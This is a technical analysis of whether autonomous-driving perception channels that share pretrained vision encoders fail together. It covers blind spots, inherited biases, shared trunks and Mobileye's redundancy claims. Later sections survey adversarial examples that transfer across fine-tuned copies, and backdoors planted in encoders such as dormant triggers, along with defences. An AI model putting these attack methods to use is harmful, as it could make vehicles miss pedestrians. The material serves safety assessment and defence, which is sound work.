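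The bias was removed from DINOv2 by replacing the mechanism that tells the network where each patch is with one based only on the distance between patches, then training the network to reproduce its original features. R² fell to −0.06. With a more conventional replacement, the network relearned the bias from the features it was copying. A student distilled from a DINO model might pick up the bias in the same way.

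The practical harm was clearest in unusual images. Small classifiers that used DINOv2 features to label battery materials from a few examples made errors across whole regions of the image, such as the centre or the bottom. On a natural photograph, the biased and corrected encoders differed little. Full fine-tuning may reduce the problem further. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that ImageNet pretraining passes on some positional bias, but fine-tuned classifiers had slightly less than those trained from scratch.

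In road images, most pedestrians appear in a band around the horizon, so the target data partly support position as a cue. Two detectors built on the same frozen DINO encoder might both learn to expect people in that band and miss someone lying just in front of the bumper. To check for this, a developer could place the same pedestrian at many positions in the two cameras' views and count the positions where both detectors miss the pedestrian.

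## What can an upstream encoder hide from every channel built on it?

A developer with the right images may be able to correct an inherited bias, such as the response to chain-link patterns, by training a head to weigh the cue correctly, because the encoder's features still differ between scenes with and without it. This doesn't work for a blind spot, where the encoder gives two different scenes the same features. The only remedy then is to change the encoder or add another source of information.

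### When two scenes have the same features

Let f be a frozen encoder, x₁ an image of an empty road, and x₂ the same road with a person lying on it. If f(x₁) = f(x₂), then

h(f(x₁)) = h(f(x₂)) for every head h

If the encoder gives the same features to a scene with a person and a scene without one, every head built on it is wrong about at least one of them, and a larger head or more training images can't change this. In principle, channel A could report a person in both scenes and channel B in neither, and the car would still brake. But training tends to push both heads toward the same answer. If 1 in 500 training scenes with these features contains a person, the most accurate score a head can learn for them is 0.2%, so both detectors miss the person.

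Features are more often similar than identical. The difference in output then depends on the head's sensitivity L, the most its output can change per unit of distance between features:

|h(u) − h(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖

Many encoders scale their output vectors to length 1. Two such vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so the distance is 0.32 at a similarity of 0.95 and 0.89 at a similarity of 0.6. To raise the pedestrian score from 0.2 to 0.8 between two scenes, a head needs a sensitivity (change in score per unit of distance) of at least 1.9 when the similarity is 0.95, but only 0.67 when it is 0.6.

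This limit is less strict than the one set by an exact match, because training can produce a more sensitive head. But that head also responds more to glare or sensor noise that moves the features in the same direction as a person does.

The two pedestrian detectors have separate cameras, so the encoder has to fail on both views before both channels miss the person. Cameras with very different views make a failure on both less likely.

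### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for near-matches of this kind in CLIP, using DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, as a reference. They took image pairs from ImageNet and a collection of web images, selecting those with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

For each of 150 image pairs, researchers wrote a simple question about a visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. They tested multimodal models (language models that also accept images) on these questions. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5, an open model built on a frozen CLIP encoder,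 got 24.7%. Only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing.

Newer models do better. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. This is apparently the share of individual questions answered correctly, for which guessing gives 50%, since the paper lists LLaVA-1.5 at 57.7%.

To see whether the failures came from CLIP, Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and correlated CLIP's accuracy on each kind with that of each multimodal model. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP. We would expect this if the models inherited CLIP's failures, but each correlation rests on only nine points, and two closed Google models, Bard and Gemini, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72. The Google models may have used similar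 encoders, or some kinds of question may be hard for any model.

A larger encoder of the same type did not reliably help. Across ten CLIP-type models, the best score on orientation was 4 of 15 pairs, and the largest, with five billion parameters, scored 2.

Adding DINOv2's features helped somewhat. The original LLaVA got 5.5% of pairs right with CLIP alone and 18.7% with a blend that was three-quarters DINOv2, but the blend made it worse at following instructions. When Tong and colleagues instead alternated the two encoders' features in LLaVA-1.5, its score rose from 24.7% to 31.3% at the same image size.

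With DINOv2 as its only encoder, the original LLaVA got only 13.4% of these pairs right. The researchers chose only pairs that DINOv2 separates, so a blind spot in the encoder can't explain the failures. The rest of the model must have made poor use of the encoder's features.

The search also can't find pairs that CLIP and DINOv2 both confuse, which would be the most dangerous pairs in a car with one channel built on each. The test doesn't measure how often such pairs occur on roads either.

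### Missing or just unread?

Encoders like CLIP divide an image into patches and compute features for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole image. Tong and colleagues compared summary vectors. In one version of SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, a 384×384-pixel colour image contains 442,368 numbers and its summary vector contains 1,152. Many different images must therefore have nearly the same summary. The patch features contain 839,808 numbers, more than the image itself, so they can hold much more detail than the summary.

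Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, argued that the patch features contain much of the supposedly missing information. They tested models on pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP, which compares its summary vector with a caption, matched both photographs correctly in 1.9% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5, which passes all the patch features from the same frozen encoder to a language model, did so in 93.2%. To test this explanation, they retrained LLaVA with the summary vector as its only visual input. It scored 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with patch features.

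Two later studies found a similar gap with much simpler readouts:

| Study and task | Guessing | One vector per image | Patch features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: left or right, both photographs correct | 25% | 8.7% | 68.9% |
| Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026): small coloured shape in clutter, before and after a change | 2.8% | 3.5% | 93.5% |
| Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026): left, right, above or below | 25% | 48–51% | 81–99% |

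In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain why a single vector loses small objects. If the vector is the average of N patches, and a change to the object affects M of them, then

change in the average ≈ (M/N) × average change in the affected patches

When an object covers 4 of 729 patches, averaging shrinks a change in it to about 0.5% of its original size, so changes elsewhere in the scene can easily outweigh it. In the test scenes, irrelevant objects caused 7 to 15 times as much variation as altering the target did. A small trained component that gave more weight to the relevant patches reduced this ratio to about 0.3.

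The gap was smaller on natural photographs containing two objects of the same kind in different colours. Patch features gave both colours correctly in 17% of cases, compared with about 4% for a single vector. Supplying the object's location raised the figure to only 33%, partly because the colour labels were unreliable.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten encoders and found two separate problems. On simple photographs, a small classifier using the summary vector told left from right with 65% to 94% accuracy, but comparing the same vector with captions did no better than guessing, so the comparison didn't use information that the vector contained. In artificial images where only the arrangement changed, the summary vectors of nine encoders showed whether two objects were side by side or one above the other, but not which object was on the left or on top. The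 patch features still contained this information.

A readout can prove that an encoder's features contain information, but not that they lack it. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reported that vision encoders are significantly limited in their ability to capture arrangement. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 frozen encoders using averaged patch features and cautioned that poor results may only reflect the limits of that readout. To show that two channels share a blind spot, a reviewer therefore has to test the features that the channels' heads receive.

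### Blind spots at fixed positions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, tested an encoder's patch features directly. They filled a 512 × 512 pixel image with a grid of coloured cells and trained a small network to recover each cell's colour from the features. With three colours, guessing is right about 33% of the time.

Much of the information was again present in the encoder's features, but the full model did not use it. Qwen3-VL-8B got 35% of the cells right when asked to write out a 12 × 12 grid. The small network, using features from the same model's encoder, got every cell right on a 32 × 32 grid.

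The small network also made mistakes on denser grids, and they clustered at the same positions in the image whatever the grid size. Different Qwen3-VL models use two sizes of SigLIP2 encoder, and both sizes had the same main weak positions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' shared architecture and pretraining data. Two channels with different-sized encoders from one family might therefore have weak spots in the same places.

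They also compared the original encoders with the versions inside finished multimodal models, whose developers had trained the encoder further on material such as charts and documents. The table gives the percentage of cells recovered before and after this training.

| Encoder and finished model | 32 × 32 grid | 48 × 48 grid | 64 × 64 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 in Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.4 → 100 | 57.9 → 72.3 | 47.2 → 54.8 |
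| Small InternViT in InternVL3.5-8B | 100 → 100 | 70.9 → 98.8 | 56.2 → 69.3 |
| Large InternViT in InternVL3.5-38B | 100 → 100 | 99.97 → 100 | 68.0 → 73.3 |

Further training almost eliminated some weak positions, but many remained where they had been in the original encoder. On the 48 × 48 grid, the training removed nearly all of the small InternViT's errors but only about a third of SigLIP2's. Qwen's developers also replaced the mechanism that encodes each patch's position, which may account for some of SigLIP2's improvement.

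The cells in the densest grid are 8 pixels wide, and the encoders' patches are 16. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 100 metres away appears 17 pixels high, about the height of one patch. Losing detail at this scale could matter for distant pedestrians, although recovering the colour of every cell is harder than noticing a person.

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examined a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. When the light fell in a particular horizontal band of the image, the detector gave it a score of only 7%. Moving the image up or down made the same light easy to detect.

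The cause was padding, the border of zeros that many convolutional networks add at each layer. It left lines in the features that made the head more likely to predict "background" in that band. Training on road scenes had not prevented this, but padding with mirrored edge values instead of zeros largely removed the problem. Alsallakh and colleagues call the band a blind spot. It may be a bias in the sense used here, since they did not test whether a different head could have detected the light from the same features.

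Padding also affects widely used pretrained networks. The standard ImageNet image size of 224 pixels makes ResNets apply padding unevenly, and several had visibly lopsided filters as a result. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimated that at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks specialise in detecting padding. It left open whether fine-tuning removes them. Two backbones with separately trained weights could have similar weak bands if they use the same architecture and image size.

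### What full fine-tuning can recover

The argument about identical features applies only while the encoder is frozen. Full fine-tuning can change the layers that gave two scenes the same features. If the training set includes images of people lying on the road, labelled differently from images of empty road, separating their features lowers the loss. Without such images, the features would separate only by chance.

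Fine-tuning can't restore detail that is lost before the image reaches the network. If both channels shrink their camera images to a quarter of the original width and height, the distant pedestrian is about 4 pixels high in both, whatever weights the networks use.

The training task matters too. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou fine-tuned a CLIP model in three ways on 256,000 image-caption pairs, and its accuracy at matching left and right to captions stayed between 48.5% and 51.5%. A readout of the patch features was 70% to 76% accurate both before and after fine-tuning. The features still held the information, but the model had not learned to use it for matching. Detector training supplies a more direct signal, because the loss depends on where the network places each box.

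Fine-tuning an encoder can improve test results without recovering lost information. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) found that further training of CLIP made information in its features easier to read out, and argued that poor results beforehand need not have meant the information was missing. Recovering information and making it easier to read out would both help a detector, but if the information was there all along, a better head on the frozen encoder might have been enough.

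### From image-language models to road detectors

CLIP's most dramatic failures probably don't carry over to detectors. They arise when a model compresses the image into one vector and compares it with a caption, whereas a detector normally uses features from many positions and outputs coordinates. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested an open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects named in words, on the photographs that CLIP could not match to "left" or "right". Comparing the centres of the detector's boxes gave the correct answer 99.0% of the time.

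Frozen features can also support strong detection overall. *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on the COCO photographs from a detector with 100 million trainable parameters on top of a frozen backbone. However, these results are averages, so they are weak evidence about rare blind spots.

Small objects are a more plausible shared weakness. *FocusOVD* (2026) notes that in open-vocabulary detectors with a frozen image-language backbone, the features of small objects are easily diluted when the detector combines features from different scales. This dilution happens after the encoder, so if two teams build different heads, one channel might avoid it, but detail missing from the encoder's patch features would affect both channels.

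A monitor that looks for missed pedestrians can miss them too if it shares an encoder with the detectors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares the detector YOLOv8 with frozen DINO features to predict when the detector has missed someone, and warns that the method may degrade on images far from DINO's training data. If the detectors used the same frozen DINO encoder, the monitor would also miss any person whose presence didn't change the encoder's features.

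None of these studies measured how often two road detectors miss the same pedestrian because of a blind spot in their shared encoder. A developer could start by comparing how much adding a pedestrian to a road image changes the nearby patch features with how much shadows or passing cars change them. Images where the pedestrian makes little difference would be good candidates for testing both finished channels together.

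## Can one manipulated input or tampered model defeat every channel?

An adversarial example is an input manipulated so that it looks almost unchanged to a person but gets very different features from the encoder. This is the reverse of a blind spot, where two different scenes get nearly the same features. Every head built on the encoder then works from a false description of the scene, and training on ordinary images has not prepared any of them for it. The detection head may report an empty road while the segmentation head labels a pedestrian there as pavement.

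In the linear example of fine-tuning, both channels kept the public checkpoint's weight on the third coordinate, so one change along that coordinate made both miss the person. Anyone with the checkpoint can see that this is its largest weight and prepare such a change without access to either finished channel.

### Why ordinary failure rates don't apply

Let p(x) be how often scene x occurs on the road, and let m(x) be 1 if both channels miss the pedestrian in it and 0 otherwise. Then

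joint miss rate on ordinary roads = Σ p(x) m(x)

joint miss rate under attack = max m(x), over the scenes the attacker can bring about

An attacker chooses the scene, so its natural frequency, p(x), no longer matters. If a pattern that defeats both channels appears by chance in one scene in a trillion, it adds almost nothing to the ordinary rate of joint failure, and a test on 3 million scenes would almost certainly not include it. But an attacker may be able to put that pattern in front of the car whenever they want. Two channels could therefore fail independently on ordinary roads, with a joint-failure ratio R of 1, and still share a weakness that one input exploits.

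R is also a poor summary of an attack's results. If a manipulation makes each channel fail on 95% of images, two independent channels would both fail on 90%, so R can't exceed 1.05 even if the channels fail on exactly the same images. The share of manipulated inputs that defeat both channels is a more useful measure.

### One input, several tasks

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) disturbed the features of public encoders without using information about the heads, then measured the damage to several tasks. All scores are percentages.

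| Encoder and task | Original images | Manipulated images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, classifying objects | 96.3 | 0.1 |
| DINOv2, outlining objects | 81.4 | 11.6 |
| DINOv2, finding photographs of the same building | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| CLIP, naming objects | 56.0 | 0.03 |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma, yes-or-no questions | 95.9 | 76.0 |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma, open questions | 76.9 | 41.6 |

In the first two rows, two heads for different tasks run on copies of one frozen backbone, which is close to the case of the two pedestrian detectors. Attacks designed for one head did less damage to the other. The classifier was still right 40.6% of the time under an attack on the outlining head, but disturbing the shared features made both heads fail almost completely.

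Ordinary robustness tests gave no warning of this. Blurring the images or compressing them heavily left the DINOv2 classifier at least 94% accurate.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) also found that a single disturbance harmed classification, retrieval, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. The attack harmed some tasks more than others depending on which part of the encoder it disturbed, so two heads that rely on different features from one backbone may not be equally vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that attacking one task affected the others in a driving network with one shared encoder.

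An attack that only scrambles the features may make the two channels disagree, which a monitor could detect. But *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports attacks that steer models towards a chosen wrong output without knowledge of the models' task, for encoders pretrained in ten different ways. If both channels wrongly reported an empty road, comparing them would not reveal the error.

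These experiments altered image files, but the two pedestrian detectors have separate cameras, so an attacker would have to alter both image streams or place something in view of both cameras. Pulfer and colleagues note that their manipulation fails when the image is resized or flipped, which limits its use in the real world. A visible patch is a more plausible threat. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023), one patch pasted onto many images changed the classifier's answer more than 90% of the time on average, compared with about 76% for a faint pattern spread over the whole image. These patches were also digital, so the results don't show how well a printed patch would work from two angles.

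### Do fine-tuned copies stay vulnerable?

The largest study of this question is *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 352 image classifiers from 21 families of pretrained backbones, varying the dataset, the number of layers in the head and whether training changed the whole network or only the head. In about 20,000 comparisons, they manipulated images using one model and tested them on another with the same backbone.

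When developers had trained only the head, these attacks worked almost as well as attacks made with full access to the target. Full fine-tuning made these attacks much less effective. The number of layers in the head hardly mattered, so giving two channels different heads on one frozen backbone would be weak protection.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried attacks based on the public backbone alone. These outperformed nearly all the attacks prepared on related models and remained highly effective regardless of how developers had tuned the target. For one ResNet-50, having the backbone's weights was at least as useful to an attacker as knowing everything about the target's training except the weights. They also report outperforming a strong attack that only queries the target, but they allowed that attack just 10 queries per image, and such methods typically need at least 1,000.

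Pulfer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning protected models much more. They used three public encoders to create manipulated images, then tested the images on versions of those encoders adapted to ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of manipulated images that each version still classified correctly.

| Encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
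| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, helped little. Full fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy, at least against an attacker who had only the public version of the model.

In a 2023 study, Zhou and colleagues found instead that their attacks still worked very well after full fine-tuning, and also after pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. The amount of training may explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned small ResNet-18 encoders on a small amount of data, while Pulfer and colleagues used over a million ImageNet images. The two studies also used different attacks. A supplier therefore can't cite full fine-tuning as a defence without testing the particular channel.

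Attacks on robot models partly transfer between related models. *TRAP* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded 48% of the time on one fine-tuned model and 18% of the time on the pretrained model it was tuned from. For two variants of another robot model, the figures were 33% and 9%.

### What does a different backbone buy?

If an attack prepared on channel A nearly always defeats A, its success rate on channel B is roughly the share of manipulated inputs that defeat both. Experiments on attack transfer between models therefore give a direct estimate of how much diversity protects against an attacker with full access to one channel.

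Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer among 18 encoders and found it rare. It was more likely between encoders of different sizes with the same kind of pretraining, but still inconsistent. They found no clear pattern in where it occurred, so a reviewer could not have predicted from a list of the encoders which pairs were safe.

How well an attack transfers between two backbones can also depend on which one it was prepared on. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen backbones. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time between CLIP and Swin, another vision transformer. DINOv2 strongly resisted attacks prepared on the other two, but attacks prepared on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin. A car with one channel on CLIP and one on DINOv2 might therefore be safer against an attacker who knows only the CLIP channel than against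 one who knows only the DINOv2 channel.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) trained 60 detectors to separate the causes of transfer, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rates of two standard attacks, with the other properties held fixed.

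| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every kind of difference helped, but which one helped most depended on the attack. Two channels with different architectures and the same pretraining data would be well protected against one of these attacks but less so against the other. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each detector came from a single training run and many were not very accurate.

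Averaged over all the other detectors as sources, the attacks succeeded only 7% and 20% of the time. That average understates the risk if the attacker can try more than one source. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if any attack from a pool of sources fooled the target. The success rate was then 64%, even without sources that had the target's architecture or its complete set of training images. This is an upper bound, because they chose the best attack for each image after the fact and the pool still included detectors with the same pretraining as the target. But an attacker who could test many attempts on a copy of the product might get close to that rate.

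The 2023 study also found that attacks transferred between encoders with different pretraining data and methods. All its encoders were ResNet-18s, and this shared architecture may explain why attacks transferred more easily than in Pulfer and colleagues' tests.

### How well do defences work?

Much the same group later tested several simple remedies in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024). They tried 19 ways of altering the input, such as blurring and compression, but one attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time at the harshest setting. Pruning made little difference until it had removed 60% of the weights, by which point ordinary accuracy had fallen by almost 30%. After distillation into a new network, attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average.

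Adversarial training, which adds manipulated images to the training set, works better, but average attack success stayed above 50% when only the head was trained this way. Training the whole network this way improved resistance but damaged the pretrained features and lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The 2024 study's own method, Gen-AF, is designed to limit this damage by changing the encoder cautiously and then retraining the layers that matter least for resistance.

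In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) got better results than Gen-AF by combining three encoders in a system called ZePAD. Two are public encoders with different pretraining, hardened by adversarial training, and the third learns only from ordinary local images. On a set of ten kinds of object, ZePAD classified 72% to 78% of manipulated images correctly across five attacks, compared with 62% to 69% for Gen-AF. It also classified 82% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 69% for Gen-AF.

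A separate test on animal photographs shows how much of the gain came from using several encoders:

| System | Ordinary images correct | Manipulated images correct |
|---|---|---|
| One encoder, no defence | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| Three encoders, no adversarial training | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Three encoders with adversarial training | 91.7% | 74.7% |

More than half the improvement came without any adversarial training, which supports using differently pretrained backbones. But the attacks in this test targeted only one of the three encoders, and an attacker who knew all three could target them together.

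The best results for road signs come from the 2024 study, where Gen-AF correctly classified an average of about 94% of manipulated German traffic signs using encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. Lei and colleagues report 75% for ZePAD against the same type of attack, but the set-ups differ, so the two figures are hard to compare. Even at 94%, about one manipulated sign in 17 causes an error, far more than the 1 miss in 1,000 assumed for the pedestrian detectors on ordinary roads.

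Hardening one model can also make attacks on others easier. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 models and found that manipulated images prepared on adversarially trained models transferred better to other models than those prepared on ordinary ones. A hardened public checkpoint could therefore protect the channels built on it while helping attackers prepare images that fool a channel with a different backbone.

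Another approach is to detect the manipulation. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) checks whether a network's segmentation and depth outputs are consistent with the input image. The check worked about equally well whichever task the attack targeted. It also worked against attacks designed to evade it, probably because it is hard to make outputs both wrong and consistent with the image. Lei and colleagues instead compared the confidence of their hardened and ordinary encoders, which identified manipulated images with 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 72% on traffic signs. Such checks would be most useful alongside a hardened encoder, since they miss some attacks.

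### Tampered encoders

Attackers can use manipulated inputs to exploit unintended weaknesses, but they can also create a weakness by tampering with an encoder before developers download it. An encoder with such a backdoor works normally until a particular trigger appears in the image, then produces features that mislead the heads. The planted yellow square worked in a similar way, but here the attacker decides when the trigger appears. If both pedestrian detectors use the tampered encoder and the trigger is visible to both cameras, both detectors may miss the person.

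*The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes two main ways attackers in earlier research plant a backdoor in a pretrained encoder: they corrupt the pretraining data or alter the finished weights. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), such backdoors can carry over to many downstream tasks, so developers should scan the encoder itself rather than rely on checks of the finished classifier. Testing on ordinary road scenes can't replace this scan, because those scenes won't contain the trigger.

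According to the 2024 study, tampering is easier to counter than manipulated inputs because developers can clean the training data and avoid untrusted sources. That works only if they know the source, and a supplier who buys a module with an encoder already inside may not know it. Provenance tests can show that two channels derive from the same pretrained model, but not that the model is free of tampering.

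Some tools scan an encoder before use by trying to reconstruct a possible trigger, while others work as the system runs. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each image for signs that a trigger is dominating the encoder's attention. This method requires no retraining, works with many types of encoder, and suits a buyer who can't establish where an encoder came from.

Scanning the downloaded encoder may miss a backdoor, because *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) shows that a backdoor can lie dormant until a developer fine-tunes the encoder for a task the attacker anticipated. Each team would also need to scan its fine-tuned copy. If the two channels used unrelated encoders, an attacker would have to tamper with both to defeat both channels this way, although neither encoder would be safer on its own.

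## Can several heads on one shared trunk count as independent subsystems in a car?

The two pedestrian detectors in the example each have their own camera and copy of the backbone. A car maker could save computing power by running the backbone once, as a shared trunk, and attaching both heads to it. The car would still produce boxes and marked pixels, and comparing them could reveal some mistakes in each. But both outputs would depend on one set of features, computed from the same images.

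### How a multi-task network works

A network with one trunk and several heads is a multi-task network. In a car, one head might draw boxes around road users, another trace the lanes, a third estimate depth (the distance to each visible point), and a fourth mark free space (the area the car can drive into).

In training, each head has its own loss. The developer gives each loss a weight and adds them up:

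total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄

Only L₁ trains the first head, but all four losses train the trunk. Lane labels can therefore improve features that also help with pedestrians. Retraining the trunk to fix a lane problem also changes the features that every other head receives.

Car makers share trunks mainly to save computing power. If a trunk takes 9 units of computing and each head takes 1, four separate networks need 40 units, while one trunk with four heads needs 13. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 slide deck by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz of the driving-system supplier Mobileye, gives real figures. Mobileye's object detector takes in 32 images from different cameras, moments and resolutions, and divides them into 9,600 patches. A standard transformer encoder for that many patches would need about 100 trillion operations per second, but Mobileye's EyeQ6 High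 chip is rated at 34 trillion. Mobileye therefore lets the 300 patches in each image exchange information through 32 intermediate tokens instead of directly. This cuts the computation by a factor of about (300/32)², or 88, which the slides round to 100. Running a separate encoder for each task would multiply the computation that remains.

Makers also expect training on one task to improve the others. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that recordings of human driving alone teach a network rather little. A recording shows only one of many valid ways to drive through a scene, and a rare but important detail may not have affected what the driver did. Extra tasks such as detecting objects or mapping occupied space give the network more precise feedback. The two also credit pretrained image backbones with reducing shortcuts, such as using other drivers' behavior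 to decide whether to stop.

### A fault tree for a shared trunk

A fault tree shows which combinations of faults lead to a particular failure. Suppose the trunk fails on 1 frame in 10,000, leaving both heads without the information they need to find a pedestrian. On all other frames, each head misses the pedestrian 1 time in 1,000, independently of the other.

```
             both outputs miss the person
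                          |
                         OR
                       /    \
            trunk fails      AND
            1 in 10,000     /   \
                     head A       head B
                     misses       misses
                   1 in 1,000   1 in 1,000
```

With t for the trunk's failure rate and h for each head's,

P(both miss) = t + (1 − t)h² ≈ 1.01 in 10,000

P(one particular output misses) = t + (1 − t)h ≈ 11 in 10,000

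Multiplying the two outputs' total miss rates would suggest that both miss the person in about 1.2 frames per million. The true rate is 101 per million, so the joint-failure ratio R is about 83.

The trunk causes only 1 in 11 of each output's misses but 99% of the joint misses. A team that works on the most common cause of misses would therefore concentrate on the heads. Halving both heads' own miss rates would nearly halve each output's misses but reduce joint misses by less than 1%. Adding a third head would hardly help either. All three outputs would miss the person on about 1 frame in 10,000, whereas multiplying their total miss rates as if they were independent gives about 1.3 in a billion.

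The same tree can describe two separate networks that started from one checkpoint. Suppose each channel has its own copy of the trunk and, after fine-tuning, half of the trunk's failures are common to both copies and the other half are unrelated. Both channels then miss the person on about 0.5 frames in 10,000, which is half the rate for a shared trunk but still 42 times the rate you get by multiplying the two channels' miss rates.

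The fault tree underestimates how often the heads fail together, because difficult scenes make them do so even when the trunk works. It also treats each frame separately. A miss that lasts one frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, but if the trunk's features omit a person, the heads may keep missing that person for as long as the car approaches.

Heads on one trunk can count as redundant for faults that arise in the heads, but they are a single subsystem for faults in the trunk or in the images it receives.

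### Mobileye's separate sensor channels

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings, and Mobileye has built development cars that can drive on either channel alone. According to its annual report for 2025, Mobileye also plans to partly separate the hardware in Chauffeur, a future system that lets the driver look away from the road. One board would handle camera perception, and the other would handle radar-lidar perception and combine the two channels' outputs.

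This design is much stronger than two heads on one trunk, but Mobileye's safety argument also relies on multiplying failure rates. Mobileye's page about its safety method gives the probability of missing an object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. An older text by Shashua, republished in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, compares the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same time.

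Mobileye uses the multiplication to argue that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of test data, instead of the hundreds of millions needed for a system that fuses its sensors early. The arithmetic works if failures are independent, since 10,000 times 10,000 is 100 million. But if R were 100, two channels that each fail in 1 hour out of 10,000 would fail together in 1 hour out of a million. The annual report qualifies this slightly, describing the radar's failure modes as "almost fully independent" of the cameras'. Even weak dependence matters at such low failure rates, as the correlation formula for redundant networks showed.

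Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz do state the assumption openly in their slides. They describe a way to combine three systems when a simple majority vote is impossible, for example when each system gives a slightly different position for the lane. The Primary proposes an answer and the Guardian judges whether it is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car uses the Fallback's answer. The result is wrong only when at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability ε, independently of the others,

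P(wrong result) = 3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. If a tenth of the Primary's and the Guardian's failures have a common cause that makes both fail at once, the rate of wrong results rises to about 103 in a million. Even a perfect Fallback can't help in those cases, because the Guardian accepts the wrong answer and the car never uses the Fallback's answer.

The two sensor channels could have a common cause of failure in their training. The slides describe one large offline teacher network that Mobileye distills into smaller student networks for its products. They also describe automatic labelling by a foundation model, which Mobileye trains on unlabelled data and then fine-tunes on a smaller labelled set. Mobileye does not specify in the slides whether the radar-lidar networks learn from this teacher or these labels. If they do, both channels could inherit the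 same omissions.

Unlike the networks in the car, the labelling model can use later frames, in which a hidden object may have come into view, and recordings from an expensive lidar that covers all directions. Mobileye also employs thousands of outside annotators. These measures should reduce the number of shared mistakes, but they are not evidence that the remaining mistakes differ between the channels.

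Mobileye claims further redundancy inside the camera channel. It can detect a vehicle by recognising its appearance in one image or by triangulation, which calculates distance from the vehicle's position in several images. These methods could fail differently. For example, a lifelike picture of a truck might fool the recognition method, while triangulation would find a flat surface. Some of that difference disappears if both methods take their features from one trunk, and Mobileye does not specify in its description whether they do. Its *Compound AI* (2025) post also describes the paths through different sensors, AI methods and maps as independent, but does not list the models they use.

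One part of the design clearly uses a shared network. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz mention an extra head on their main network that outputs driving commands directly. They call it a "low MTBF redundant component", meaning a backup with a comparatively short mean time between failures.

Two other relevant facts about Mobileye don't settle whether the channels are independent. Mobileye explains in *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) that its vision-language model advises the planner but stays outside the safety loop, so an error inherited from a pretrained language model should not directly disable the emergency response. Mobileye (2026) also reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended its safety management system in March. Approval of such a system, which governs how a company handles safety, does not establish how often the channels fail on the same input.

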